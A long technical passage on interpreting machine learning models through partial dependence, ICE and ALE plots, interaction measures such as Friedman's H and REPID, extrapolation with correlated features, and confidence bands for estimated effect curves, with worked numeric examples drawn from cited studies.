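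H is least reliable for features that hardly matter. Its numerator and denominator are then both close to zero, so their ratio can be large by chance, as *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains. In a simulation from *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, the true interaction was between x₁ and x₂, but H was highest for the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), four features with no effect on the target. Friedman and Popescu advise computing H only for features that are important to the model, which would probably have prevented this error.

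Researchers have not agreed on how high H must be for an interaction to count as strong. H can exceed 1, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), and it becomes less stable when analysts compute it on a sample of rows to save time. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that bias in the partial dependence curves, a particular problem when features are correlated, inflates H.

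Because H has no threshold, Friedman and Popescu estimate the values it takes when there are no interactions. They fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors among the rows to create artificial targets, retrain the full model on these targets and recompute H. In their test with 100 features, ten such runs were enough to set a baseline. H was well above this baseline for the three features in the strongest interaction, and somewhat less so for the two in a weaker one. The drawback is that the model has to be retrained for every run.

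### Splitting the data until the curves agree

Regional methods divide the rows into groups with similar ICE curves and draw a separate PDP for each group. They aim to give a readable description of how the feature affects different rows, which neither H nor an ICE plot provides. For f = x₁x₂, they would ideally produce a falling line labelled "x₂ = −1" and a rising line labelled "x₂ = +1".

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) first clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, then looks for the single yes-or-no question about the features that best separates each cluster from the rest. It merges clusters whose questions are nearly the same. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the PDP for hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE separated out weekends and holidays, when ridership rises more steadily, although nobody had singled out working days as a feature to check.

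Britton found that the features in these questions were also among the three with the highest H for the plotted feature in 60 to 66 per cent of cases on three datasets, compared with 23 to 30 per cent expected by chance. Given the weaknesses of H, this is only moderately reassuring. VINE also has a more basic problem: it forms the clusters before it looks for a description, so a simple description may not exist. The questions for different clusters can overlap, and some rows may fit none of them. Herbinger and colleagues ran VINE with five clusters on simulated data and got groups that still mixed rising and falling curves.

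Their own method, REPID, avoids this by considering only groups that a simple rule can describe. It grows a decision tree whose splits make the ICE curves within each group as alike as possible. The following steps apply it to f = x₁x₂ with four rows, in which x₂ is −1, −1, 1 and 1 and an irrelevant feature x₃ is 0, 1, 0 and 1.

1. Compute each row's ICE curve on a grid, here x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. Two rows have the values (1, 0, −1) and two have (−1, 0, 1).
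2. Subtract each curve's own mean, so that only its shape counts. The means here are already zero.
3. At each grid point, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average, then add the results for all grid points. The average curve is zero, so the total is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8.
4. For every feature other than x₁ and every possible cut-off, divide the rows into two groups and repeat step 3 within each. Splitting on x₂ puts identical curves together, for a total of 0. Splitting on x₃ leaves one rising and one falling curve in each group, for a total of 4 + 4 = 8.
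5. Keep the split with the lowest total, which is the one on x₂, and continue within each group until further splits bring too little improvement.

The share of the original total that a feature's splits remove measures its interaction with the plotted feature. Here it is 100 per cent for x₂ and zero for x₃. Unlike H, this measure does not depend on main effects. The main effect of x₁ is the same in every curve, so subtracting the average in step 3 removes it. The main effects of other features only shift the curves, and step 2 removes those shifts.

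Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on 500 rows with six features, generated from

y = 0.2x₁ − 8x₂ + 8x₂ · [x₁ > 0] + 16x₂ · [x₃ = 0] + noise.

The slope of x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. For a trained random forest (an average of many decision trees, 500 in this case), REPID first split the x₂ curves on x₃, which removed 83.5 per cent of the disagreement. It then split both halves on x₁, which removed another 14 per cent. It made no splits on the three irrelevant features. In the formula, x₃ accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in slope and x₁ for 20 per cent, so REPID ranked the two features correctly and came close to their actual shares.

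For a random forest trained on 891 passengers of the *Titanic*, the PDP shows predicted survival falling with age up to about 20 and then levelling off. Splitting the passengers into regions with REPID showed that this drop was steep for men in the middle and lower classes. Predicted survival was high at any age for women in better classes and for women in the middle and lower classes who had paid a high fare. Even with up to three levels of splits, the regions removed only 64 per cent of the disagreement between the curves.

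### What the regions cost

REPID grows a separate tree for each plotted feature, so the regions for age may differ from the regions for fare. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with GADGET, which looks for splits that reduce the total disagreement across several features, so that all the plots share one set of regions. In a test with a neural network, the slope of x₁ was 3 for positive x₃ and −3 otherwise. A single split at x₃ = −0.003 removed 98.6 per cent of the disagreement for x₁ and 99 per cent for all three features together.

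Even when all features share the same regions, each feature needs a separate curve in each region, so ten features and five regions give fifty curves. The reader also has to remember which conditions define each region. Stopping after one or two splits keeps the result readable but may miss weaker interactions. The analyst controls the number of splits through the tree's maximum depth, the minimum number of rows per region and the minimum improvement required for a further split, none of which has an obviously correct setting.

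The regions GADGET finds can also change from one sample to the next. In one of its simulations, the data had five regions with different slopes. Over 30 repetitions with a random forest, the version of GADGET based on partial dependence found a median of 5 regions, with a range of 2 to 11. With gradient boosting, the range was 2 to 7. An analyst working with real data has only one sample and would have to resample the rows and repeat the whole procedure to see this variation.

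High correlation adds to the instability. When x₁ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9, the same version of GADGET chose the correct feature for its first split in only 70 per cent of 30 runs with a neural network. A version based on ALE plots, which use small changes near the observed rows, chose correctly every time. A theorem in the REPID paper states that correlation with the plotted feature does not influence the splits, but it concerns the splitting formula for a given function. The splits can still be wrong if the network behaves erratically where it had no training data.

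Some splits reflect no real interaction. To screen these out, Herbinger and colleagues propose PINT, which shuffles the targets, retrains the model and records how much the curves differ when there is no real relationship to learn. GADGET then uses only features whose curves differ clearly more than they did with shuffled targets. In a test where only x₁ and x₂ interacted, GADGET without screening also split on x₃, a near copy of x₂, and occasionally on an unrelated feature. With screening, it almost always split only on x₁ and x₂, and its trees were shallower. PINT requires retraining the model many times (100 in this test), as does Friedman and Popescu's baseline for H.

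### Measuring importance from ICE curves

Analysts sometimes rank features by the standard deviation of their PDP curves. This ranking has the same cancellation problem, so x₁ in the opening example would score zero. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, instead compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average the results. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, so does each ICE curve in the example, and x₁ scores 1.

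The score based on the PDP is never higher than the score based on ICE curves. Palar and colleagues prove this for models whose features combine by addition or multiplication. It holds more generally because averaging curves can cancel variation but cannot add any. The two scores are equal when the curves all have the same shape or differ only by positive factors, so equal scores do not rule out an interaction. In the earlier example, f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the features interact and the four curves have slopes of 3, 4, 5 and 8, but both scores are 5 times the standard deviation of x₁.

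Palar and colleagues therefore add a measure of how much the standard deviations differ between curves. It is positive for the slopes 3, 4, 5 and 8. For f = x₁x₂ it is zero, because the rising and falling lines vary by the same amount, so this measure alone would not detect the interaction that made the PDP flat. They also compute a correlation from the ICE curves to distinguish interactions that only scale a feature's effect from those that change its form. An analyst needs all three numbers, and preferably the plot.

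Palar and colleagues compared these measures with PDP-based scores, SHAP and Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The tests used an artificial function, a model of fatigue in wind turbines and a model of the airflow around a wing section. They concluded that the ICE-based scores were more informative than the PDP-based ones and that the different plots complemented each other. They assume that the inputs are independent, which is reasonable when engineers choose the design values themselves but seldom true of patient records.

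## Correlated features and predictions far from the data

Overwriting one column of a table while leaving the others unchanged can produce rows that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Setting pregnancy to "yes" in every row yields predictions for pregnant men. Shuffling a column, as some measures of feature importance do, can also produce such rows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

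Such rows at least look absurd, but Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, worries more about plausible combinations of feature values that never appeared in the training data, because a model makes predictions for them without any warning.

When two features are strongly correlated, a partial dependence plot (PDP) can average over more unrealistic combinations of their values than realistic ones. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) placed 200 points at random along the line x₂ = x₁ between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both coordinates. The correlation is about 0.97, and x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 0.2 in more than 99 per cent of such points. But the PDP at x₁ = 0.3 pairs 0.3 with all 200 values of x₂. In about 60 per cent of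 these pairs the two values differ by more than 0.2, so more than half of the average comes from a region with almost no data.

### Why the predictions there are arbitrary

A learning algorithm compares predictions with targets only at the training rows. Apley and Zhu generated their targets from x₁ + x₂². On the line x₁ = x₂, this formula gives the same values as x₂ + x₁², x₁ + x₁² and x₂ + x₂². At the point (0.2, 0.9), the four formulas give 1.01, 0.94, 0.24 and 1.71. Data close to the line provide little evidence for choosing between them, so the prediction at (0.2, 0.9) depends mostly on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

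Hooker and Mentch simulated 200 points with two features correlated at 0.9 and a target equal to x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ was irrelevant. They repeated the simulation 100 times. Where there were data, the random forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, as they should. In the empty corners, they depended on both features. A tree divides the square of feature values into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training rows in each one, so a rectangle that covers an empty corner must also include rows from outside it. At (0.9, 0.1), some trees average rows with a high x₁ and others average rows with a low x₂. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so x₂ appears to affect the target.

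When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data, the networks' predictions differed more from one another as distance from the data increased. Away from the data, a network's error is therefore closer to random than a forest's, which is largely systematic.

When features are correlated, even an accurate model can have a misleading PDP. Grömping trained two random forests on 2,000 rows generated from 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ plus noise, with a correlation of −0.9 between the features. One forest considered a single randomly chosen feature at each split and the other considered both. Each had an R² of 95.3 per cent. Over an even grid of feature values that included the corners with no data, the mean squared error was 336 for the first forest and 133 for the second. The PDP of x₂ should have risen by 0.5 per unit, but for the first forest it was almost flat.

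A linear regression with the right terms extrapolated well in the same test, with an error of 0.04, but one with the wrong terms can extrapolate badly. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of feature pairs to house prices in Boston, and it reached an R² of about 0.92 on test data. They then computed SHAP values for one house, which involves the same kind of overwriting as partial dependence. The model predicted a price of $6,000 for the actual house, but about −$1 million for one of the artificial rows. A random forest cannot make this kind of error because it averages training targets, so its predictions stay within their range. In the same study, extrapolation affected the forest's importance scores much less.

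### The tree and the fifty networks

Apley and Zhu fitted a regression tree to their 200 points, with no noise in the target. Cross-validation, which measures error on rows held out of the fit, led to a large tree of about 100 leaves. The true effect of x₁ is a straight line and that of x₂ is a parabola. The PDP of x₁ was much too high at small values of x₁, and that of x₂ was too low at small values of x₂.

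Both errors came from predictions in the corners with no data. If a tree separates the points mainly by x₂, it groups (0.2, 0.9) with the rows near (0.9, 0.9) and predicts about 1.7 instead of 1.01. In the opposite corner, it predicts about 0.24 for (0.9, 0.2) instead of 0.94. Averaging these predictions flattens the curve for x₁ and steepens the curve for x₂.

In a second experiment, Apley and Zhu added noise to the target and replaced the tree with a neural network with ten hidden units. They generated new data and refitted the network 50 times. The cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allows, but on many runs the PDPs were too inaccurate to be of much use. An analyst who had trained only one of these networks would have seen an excellent test score and a smooth curve, and would have had no sign that the PDP might be wrong.

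### Averaging over similar rows only

An obvious repair is to average only over rows whose own x₁ is close to the plotted value. Apley and Zhu call the result an M plot, short for marginal plot. (The name is unfortunate, since the M plot uses the conditional distribution and the PDP uses the marginal one.) Its definition is

M(x₁) = E[f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁].

The M plot needs no extrapolation, but it mixes the effects of correlated features. Suppose the model is a sum, f = g(x₁) + h(x₂). Then

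M(x₁) = g(x₁) + E[h(X₂) | X₁ = x₁].

The second term is constant in a PDP, but here it changes with x₁ whenever the distribution of h(X₂) shifts with x₁. For Apley and Zhu's function, x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, so the second term is close to x₁² and the M plot of x₁ is close to x₁ + x₁². By the same reasoning, the M plot of x₂ is close to x₂ + x₂². The two plots are practically the same curve, although the true effect of x₁ is linear and that of x₂ is quadratic. The M plots of the fitted tree showed the same pattern.

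Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias in regression. Regressing a target on x₁ alone attributes x₂'s contribution to x₁. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the M plot can even show an effect for a feature that the model ignores. In the earlier example, it shows an effect for height although the model uses only weight. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation for M plots.

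### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's solution is the ALE plot, which averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves. The algorithm for a feature x₁ is as follows.

1. Divide the range of x₁ into K intervals, usually at quantiles so that each contains about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, find the interval that contains its x₁. Make one prediction with x₁ moved to the upper end of that interval and one with x₁ moved to the lower end, leaving the row's other features unchanged.
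3. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
4. Average these differences over the rows in each interval.
5. Add up the averages from left to right, which gives the height of the curve at the end of each interval.
6. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Suppose f = x₁ + x₂², the data are four rows on the line x₁ = x₂, (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8), and x₁ is split into two intervals, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. For the first row, the difference is f(0.5, 0.2) − f(0, 0.2) = 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.5. x₂ contributes 0.04 to both predictions, so it cancels. The other three rows also give 0.5, so the curve rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 before centring, with the correct slope of 1. The predictions for the four rows rise from 0.24 at x₁ = 0.2 to 1.44 at x₁ = 0.8, so an M plot drawn through them has an average slope of 2.

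ALE moves no row further than the width of its interval, so most of the predictions stay near the data. In Apley and Zhu's first experiment, the ALE plots of the tree were close to the true line and the true parabola. In the second, the ALE plots were close to the true effects in all 50 runs. These tests favour ALE, because the true function is a sum and ALE recovers each term of a sum exactly, up to a constant. Partial dependence also recovers the terms, but only if the model is close to that sum in the corners without data.

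Apley and Zhu also trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from 11 features, several of them strongly correlated. In the PDP, predicted rentals keep rising with the "feeling temperature", even above 40 degrees Celsius. In the ALE plot, they peak at about 26 degrees and then fall. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE plot because it agrees with common sense. This is a reasonable argument about how cyclists behave, but it does not establish what the network would predict for a 40-degree day if the other weather readings were those of a mild day.

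ALE also needs fewer predictions than a PDP. An ALE curve takes two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, or 2n in total, while a PDP with K grid points takes K · n. With 270 patients and 100 grid points, that is 540 predictions instead of 27,000. A surface for two features takes 4n instead of K² · n. On a boosted tree ensemble for predicting income, Apley and Zhu computed an ALE curve in about 9 seconds and a PDP with 100 points in about 9 minutes. For a surface, the times were 15 seconds and 35 minutes. Exact algorithms such as WOODELF++ have since made PDPs fast for tree ensembles, so ALE's speed advantage now matters mainly for neural networks and other models without such algorithms.

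### When correlated features also interact

ALE has problems when the plotted feature both interacts and correlates with another feature. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Because x₂ averages zero, the PDP of x₁ is flat, as it was for this function in the previous section.

For a smooth function, the ALE curve with ever narrower intervals becomes an integral of average slopes:

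ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz − constant,

with the integral running from the lowest value of the feature up to x₁. The slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂. Among rows with X₁ = z, the average of x₂ is ρz. The integral of ρz is ρx₁²/2 plus a constant. Since X₁² averages 1, centring the curve gives

ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2.

The preprint of Apley and Zhu's paper omits the factor of ½ from this result. The factor follows from the integration and also appears in Grömping's more general formula. Without it, the expression is the centred M plot, because E[x₁X₂ | X₁ = x₁] = ρx₁².

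The PDP is again flat because effects cancel out, and here part of the cancellation comes from pairs such as (2, −2), which rarely occur when ρ is 0.9.

The ALE plot is a U, with a minimum of −0.45 at x₁ = 0 and values of 1.35 at x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2. It correctly shows the average effect of small changes in x₁ near real rows. Rows with x₁ near 2 have an average x₂ of 1.8, so raising x₁ a little raises their average prediction. But no row's prediction follows a U as x₁ changes, since every ICE curve of this model is a straight line. The shape also depends on the correlation. With ρ = −0.9, the same model gives an upside-down U.

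Grömping's simulated function shows how this could mislead someone. Its PDP for x₂ is a line with slope 0.5, whatever the correlation, but the ALE curve for the same function changes with the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the slope of the ALE curve is 0.14 at x₂ = 40 and 0.86 at x₂ = 60, so the effect seems to accelerate. With a correlation of −0.9, the two slopes are swapped and the effect seems to level off.

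Apley and Zhu defend this behaviour by arguing that nobody should expect the main effect to exclude an interaction with a correlated feature. Grömping replies that the same reasoning would justify the M plot, and concludes that ALE plots are conceptually flawed whenever correlations and interactions both matter. The comparison is a little harsh, because an M plot is wrong for correlated features even in a purely additive model, where an ALE plot is exactly right. But Grömping is correct that the ALE curve mixes the model's behaviour with the correlations in the data, and a reader cannot separate the two from the curve alone.

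Some descriptions of ALE don't account for this. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* calls the plots a faster and unbiased alternative to PDPs. They are unbiased for additive models and, if the features are independent, for multiplicative ones, but not in general. The manual of an R package, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* (2026), describes ALE values as unaffected by interactions. The U-shaped curve of x₁x₂ is a counterexample because it comes entirely from an interaction.

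An ALE plot joins many local changes, each averaged over different rows, so Apley and Zhu warn against reading it as what happens to one row as its feature moves across the whole range. ALE interaction surfaces need similar care because they leave out the main effects. In the income data, the interaction term fell by 0.5 for 75-year-olds when weekly working hours went from 35 to 80, but with the main effect of working hours included, the log-odds of a high income rose by about 0.6.

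ALE also reduces extrapolation but does not eliminate it. Wide intervals still move rows some distance from their observed values, while narrow ones contain few rows to average. A yes-or-no feature can only change across its whole range, so an ALE calculation for pregnancy still includes predictions for pregnant men. Borgonovo and colleagues built importance scores from ALE differences and found that extrapolation still affected one of them. Its values were far from the correct ones and sensitive to the choice of intervals.

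### Refitting the model

Hooker and Mentch propose retraining the model to avoid the artificial rows. Their main evidence concerns permutation importance, the increase in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one column. They generated 2,000 rows with ten features and a target that is a weighted sum of them. Features x₁ to x₅ all had a weight of 1, and x₉ had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and frequently above x₉ as well. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly, which suggests that the problem requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

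In the same simulation, the networks' PDPs also became more variable, and their ICE curves were far from the true lines outside the range of realistic values. More data improved the importance ranking when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, even 5,000 rows did not bring the two features down to their correct rank.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test with correlation 0.9 and again found inflated importance for forests. Their neural networks, however, gave x₁ and x₂ about the same importance as in the independent case. The degree of inflation for a neural network probably depends on how it was trained.

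Hooker and Mentch tried several alternatives. An analyst can delete or shuffle a feature, train a new model on the changed data and measure how much worse it is. The analyst can also keep the original model and draw new values of the feature from its distribution given all the others, but this requires a good model of that distribution. The alternatives gave closely matching results. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou state in the title of a later version of the paper, published in 2021, that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

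After refitting, however, an importance score measures what a feature adds once the others are available, so it may be close to zero for a feature that the existing model uses heavily. With a correlation of 0.9, all of these methods gave x₁ and x₂ low importance, because either feature can largely replace the other. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the correct value of such a conditional score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, although each feature's weight in the formula is still 1. Hooker and Mentch found a similar effect in hourly bicycle rentals, where temperature ranked high by the standard measure and low after refitting, probably because the feeling temperature carries nearly the same information.

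### Other ways to draw the curve

There is no equally simple refitting method for plots. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible for that row. Averaging only the solid parts would be a mistake, because the rows in the average would change along the axis and the result would become more like an M plot. Another option is to fit a sum of one-feature curves to the model's predictions at the real rows. This avoids extrapolation, but it cannot show interactions.

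Grömping divides the rows into groups by a feature correlated with the plotted one and draws a separate PDP for each group, only over the plotted feature's values that occur in that group. In data on 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. In the stratified plots of a random forest, predicted fuel economy fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. The method still extrapolates somewhat within each group. It resembles the regional plots of the previous section, except that the analyst chooses the grouping feature for its correlation with the plotted one.

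When dozens of features overlap, plotting them one at a time may not make sense. In *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, Brenning (2021) used a random forest that recognizes Andean rock glaciers, which are slopes of creeping, ice-rich ground. The model had 46 features, 40 of which described image texture, and a typical feature had a correlation of about 0.92 with at least one other. Brenning computed principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the features. To plot a component, the analyst changes its value, holds the row's other components fixed, converts the components back to the original 46 features and runs the unchanged model.

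The first texture component was roughly the average of all 40 texture features, and the predicted probability of a rock glacier rose with it. One curve is much easier to interpret than 40 similar ones. But uncorrelated components can still depend on each other nonlinearly, so some of the converted rows may be unrealistic.

Brenning also offers a version for single features, in which the correlated features move along with the plotted one. As in an M plot, the curve for a feature can then have a slope even though the model ignores that feature. If the model is f = x₂ and the features x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ, the curve for x₁ has slope ρ. Such a curve is labelled with one feature but describes how the prediction changes when a group of features changes together.

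### Describing the model or the data

Apley and Zhu judge each plot against the function that generated the data, and by that standard the tree's PDPs were wrong. But a PDP averages the model's own predictions, and the tree does predict badly in the empty corners, so the PDPs described the tree correctly. Molnar and colleagues summarize this position by calling such methods "true to the model" but not "true to the data".

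Being true to the model is enough for some purposes. An auditor who finds that the PDP of a loan model changes with an applicant's age knows that the model uses age. A flat curve would not prove that the model does not use age, because effects can cancel out. Being true to the model is also enough when the inputs of interest break the usual correlations. Someone may mistype a patient's height, or a loan applicant may change only one answer on a form. The model will then make a prediction far from its training data, and the analyst needs to know what it is. Molnar and colleagues accept extrapolation as the correct choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data.

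A PDP is not enough for a hospital that wants to know how predictions vary among the patients it actually treats. The PDP gives artificial rows the same weight as realistic ones, so it may be a correct average over a population that does not exist. It is also not enough to show whether a bend in the curve reflects a pattern in the data. Apley and Zhu's 50 networks predicted about equally well but had very different PDPs, so a bend in one of them may disappear when someone retrains the model. A developer can also deliberately distort curves that rest on predictions far from the data.

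An ALE plot takes little computation, so an analyst can draw it alongside the partial dependence plot. For the income data, the two sets of curves were nearly identical, which suggests that predictions far from the data had little influence there. When the curves differ, the model may be extrapolating badly, as Apley and Zhu's tree did, or the plotted feature may interact with a correlated one, as in x₁x₂, where the curves differ even though the function is exact everywhere. ICE curves with the implausible stretches marked can help distinguish these cases. If the ICE curves have different slopes within their plausible ranges, the plotted feature interacts with another near the data, and neither averaged curve describes that interaction well.

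## What the curve says about the world beyond the model

Suppose a heart disease model's PDP rises with cholesterol. Someone might conclude that the model predicts more disease when cholesterol is set higher, that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease, or that lowering a patient's cholesterol would help prevent it. The PDP is built from the model's predictions, so it directly supports only the conclusion about the model. The conclusion about people with high cholesterol also requires an accurate model, and the one about treatment requires assumptions about causes that nobody can check from the predictions.

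### The true curve and four sources of error

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher who trains a random forest on data from 918 people to predict heart disease. The predicted probability rises with age and has a small bump at around 55. The bump might reflect something about 55-year-olds, or it might vanish with a different sample. The researcher draws an M plot, but a PDP raises the same problem.

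Molnar and colleagues make this question precise by defining a true partial dependence curve. Let f(x) be the average outcome among all people with features x. Applying the partial dependence formula to f instead of the trained model gives the true curve, which an ordinary PDP estimates. The true curve does not exist if the formula requires averaging over impossible combinations of features, such as pregnant men, because f is undefined for them.

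Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the expected squared gap between the estimated curve and the true one into four parts:

mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many models trained on different samples. For partial dependence, it is the models' systematic error averaged over the marginal distribution of the other features, including regions without data. Model variance is how much the curve changes when the same algorithm is trained on a new sample.

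The two estimation terms arise because the analyst averages over a limited number of rows. Partial dependence has no estimation bias if the model wasn't trained on those rows. Its estimation variance is the variance of the ICE curves at the plotted value, divided by the number of rows. In the earlier example f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the four rows had predictions of 6, 8, 10 and 16 at x₁ = 2, which have a variance of 14. If an analyst drew 100 rows at random from these four types, the PDP at x₁ = 2 would have a variance of 0.14, so it would typically miss the correct height of 10 by about 0.4.

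When the plotted feature does not interact with the model's other features, centring makes the ICE curves identical, so even a few rows give the exact shape of the model's curve. That shape may still differ from the real relationship between the feature and the outcome.

ALE plots have the same four sources of error, but their estimation variance depends on the number of rows in each interval. They can also have estimation bias, because the intervals have a finite width and some may contain no rows.

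### Training rows or held-out rows

Analysts disagree about which rows to average over. There are more training rows, but an overfitted model may behave unusually on them. Heiß and colleagues compared the options on data from three known functions. One was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The others were the sine test function that Claes and colleagues used and a physics formula for wave interference.

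They trained two types of model on 1,250 or 10,000 rows. One was XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. The other was a generalized additive model, which in this case added up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. They tuned one version of each for accuracy and deliberately overfitted another, and they repeated every combination 30 times with new data. They then computed the curves in three ways:

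- from the same rows that trained the model;
- from a fifth of the rows, after training on the other four fifths;
- by cross-validation, which holds out each fifth in turn and averages the five resulting curves.

The bias of the PDPs was about the same with training rows, held-out rows and cross-validation, even for overfitted models, so using training rows did no noticeable harm. Holding out a single fifth of the data usually made the curves slightly worse because it left fewer rows. For tuned XGBoost with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error of the PDP for x₁ in the correlated setting was 0.281 with training rows, 0.301 with held-out rows and 0.295 with cross-validation.

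Cross-validation helped more when the model was overfitted, reducing the variance of the PDP for x₂ from 0.226 with the training rows to 0.129. A small held-out set harmed ALE much more. The variance of the overfitted model's ALE curve for x₁ was 0.101 with training rows and 0.528 with held-out rows. This is not surprising, since 250 held-out rows spread over about 100 intervals leave two or three per interval.

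Heiß and colleagues conclude that training rows are safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good choice when the model may be overfitted. They tested only two types of model and at most seven features, so their conclusions are less certain for tables with hundreds of columns.

### A smaller error for a different curve

For tuned XGBoost, the PDP of x₁ in the correlated setting was much less accurate than the ALE plot, but the two have different true curves:

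| | PDP of x₁ | ALE plot of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| True curve, centred | x₁ | x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1) |
| Error with 1,250 rows, training rows | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Error with 10,000 rows, held-out rows | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The true PDP is x₁ because x₂²/2 averages to a constant and x₁x₂ averages to zero. The true ALE curve also includes the U-shaped term from x₁x₂ described in the previous section, which is 0.45(x₁² − 1) when the correlation is 0.9.

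The ALE plot's true curve varies more than the PDP's, so a flatter target doesn't explain its advantage. Almost all of the PDP's error was bias. With 1,250 rows and held-out data, squared bias accounted for about 0.29 of the total error of 0.30, and even eight times as many rows reduced the error only to 0.18. This is probably because trees extrapolate badly into the corners without data. The tuned additive model, which can represent this function exactly or nearly exactly, had a PDP error of only 0.005 with 1,250 training rows.

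The bend in the ALE curve depends on the correlation between the features, so the curve, though accurate, may not be the one an analyst wants. An analyst who wants the average effect of changing x₁ alone needs the PDP's target, which XGBoost estimated poorly here.

### Confidence bands from refitted models

An analyst with real data does not know the true curve, but can at least measure how much the estimated one varies. Molnar and colleagues propose training the model several times on different samples of the rows, computing a PDP for each and drawing a band around the average. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use the same method with 15 refits. At each grid point, the band is

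average ± t · √((1/k + c) · s²),

where k is the number of refits, s² is the variance of the k curves at that point and t is a quantile of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The correction c is the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows.

The correction is necessary because the refitted models share many training rows, so they resemble each other more than models trained on independent samples would. Suppose 15 models each train on 80 per cent of the rows, and their predictions at age 55 have a standard deviation of 0.02. The 95 per cent band is ±0.011 without the correction and ±0.024 with c = 0.25. A bump of 0.015 at age 55 would fall outside the narrower band but within the wider one.

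The correction is only approximate, and its assumptions often fail in practice. But in Golchian and Wright's simulations, bands without it failed to contain their target far more often than they should have.

Missing values also make the bands too narrow. Golchian and Wright deleted up to 40 per cent of the values in the affected columns and filled the gaps before training. When they filled each gap only once, the bands understated the uncertainty because the analysis treated guesses as measurements. Multiple imputation fills the gaps many times with different plausible values and repeats the analysis on each completed table. This usually brought the bands' coverage closer to 95 per cent. The PDPs themselves had very little bias under any of the methods.

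A band computed from refits surrounds the learning algorithm's average curve, which may differ from the true curve. For tuned XGBoost in the correlated setting, the PDPs of x₁ varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.11, but their bias was about 0.54. Refitting would therefore have produced a fairly narrow band around the wrong curve.

Freiesleben and colleagues face the same limitation with the school grades. They draw two bands around an M plot of predicted mathematics grades. The narrower band covers the error from averaging over a limited sample, and the wider one also covers differences between refitted models. Those differences accounted for most of the uncertainty, and the band that includes them was especially wide for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17. They can read this band as one for the true average grade only if the learning algorithm is unbiased,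 which they acknowledge is a strong assumption that nobody can test.

### How far the curve can move

Confidence bands describe ordinary sampling variation. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, instead derive limits on how much a PDP can change when someone replaces the data or the model. If no prediction exceeds B in absolute value, then replacing the data changes the PDP by at most

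2B · d,

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model, and their patients differ only in smoking rate, which is 30 per cent at one and 40 per cent at the other. Then d is 0.1. If the model predicts probabilities, B is 1, so the two PDPs differ by at most 0.2 at any point. Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction halves this limit to 0.1, because it reduces B to 0.5 without changing the difference between the PDPs.

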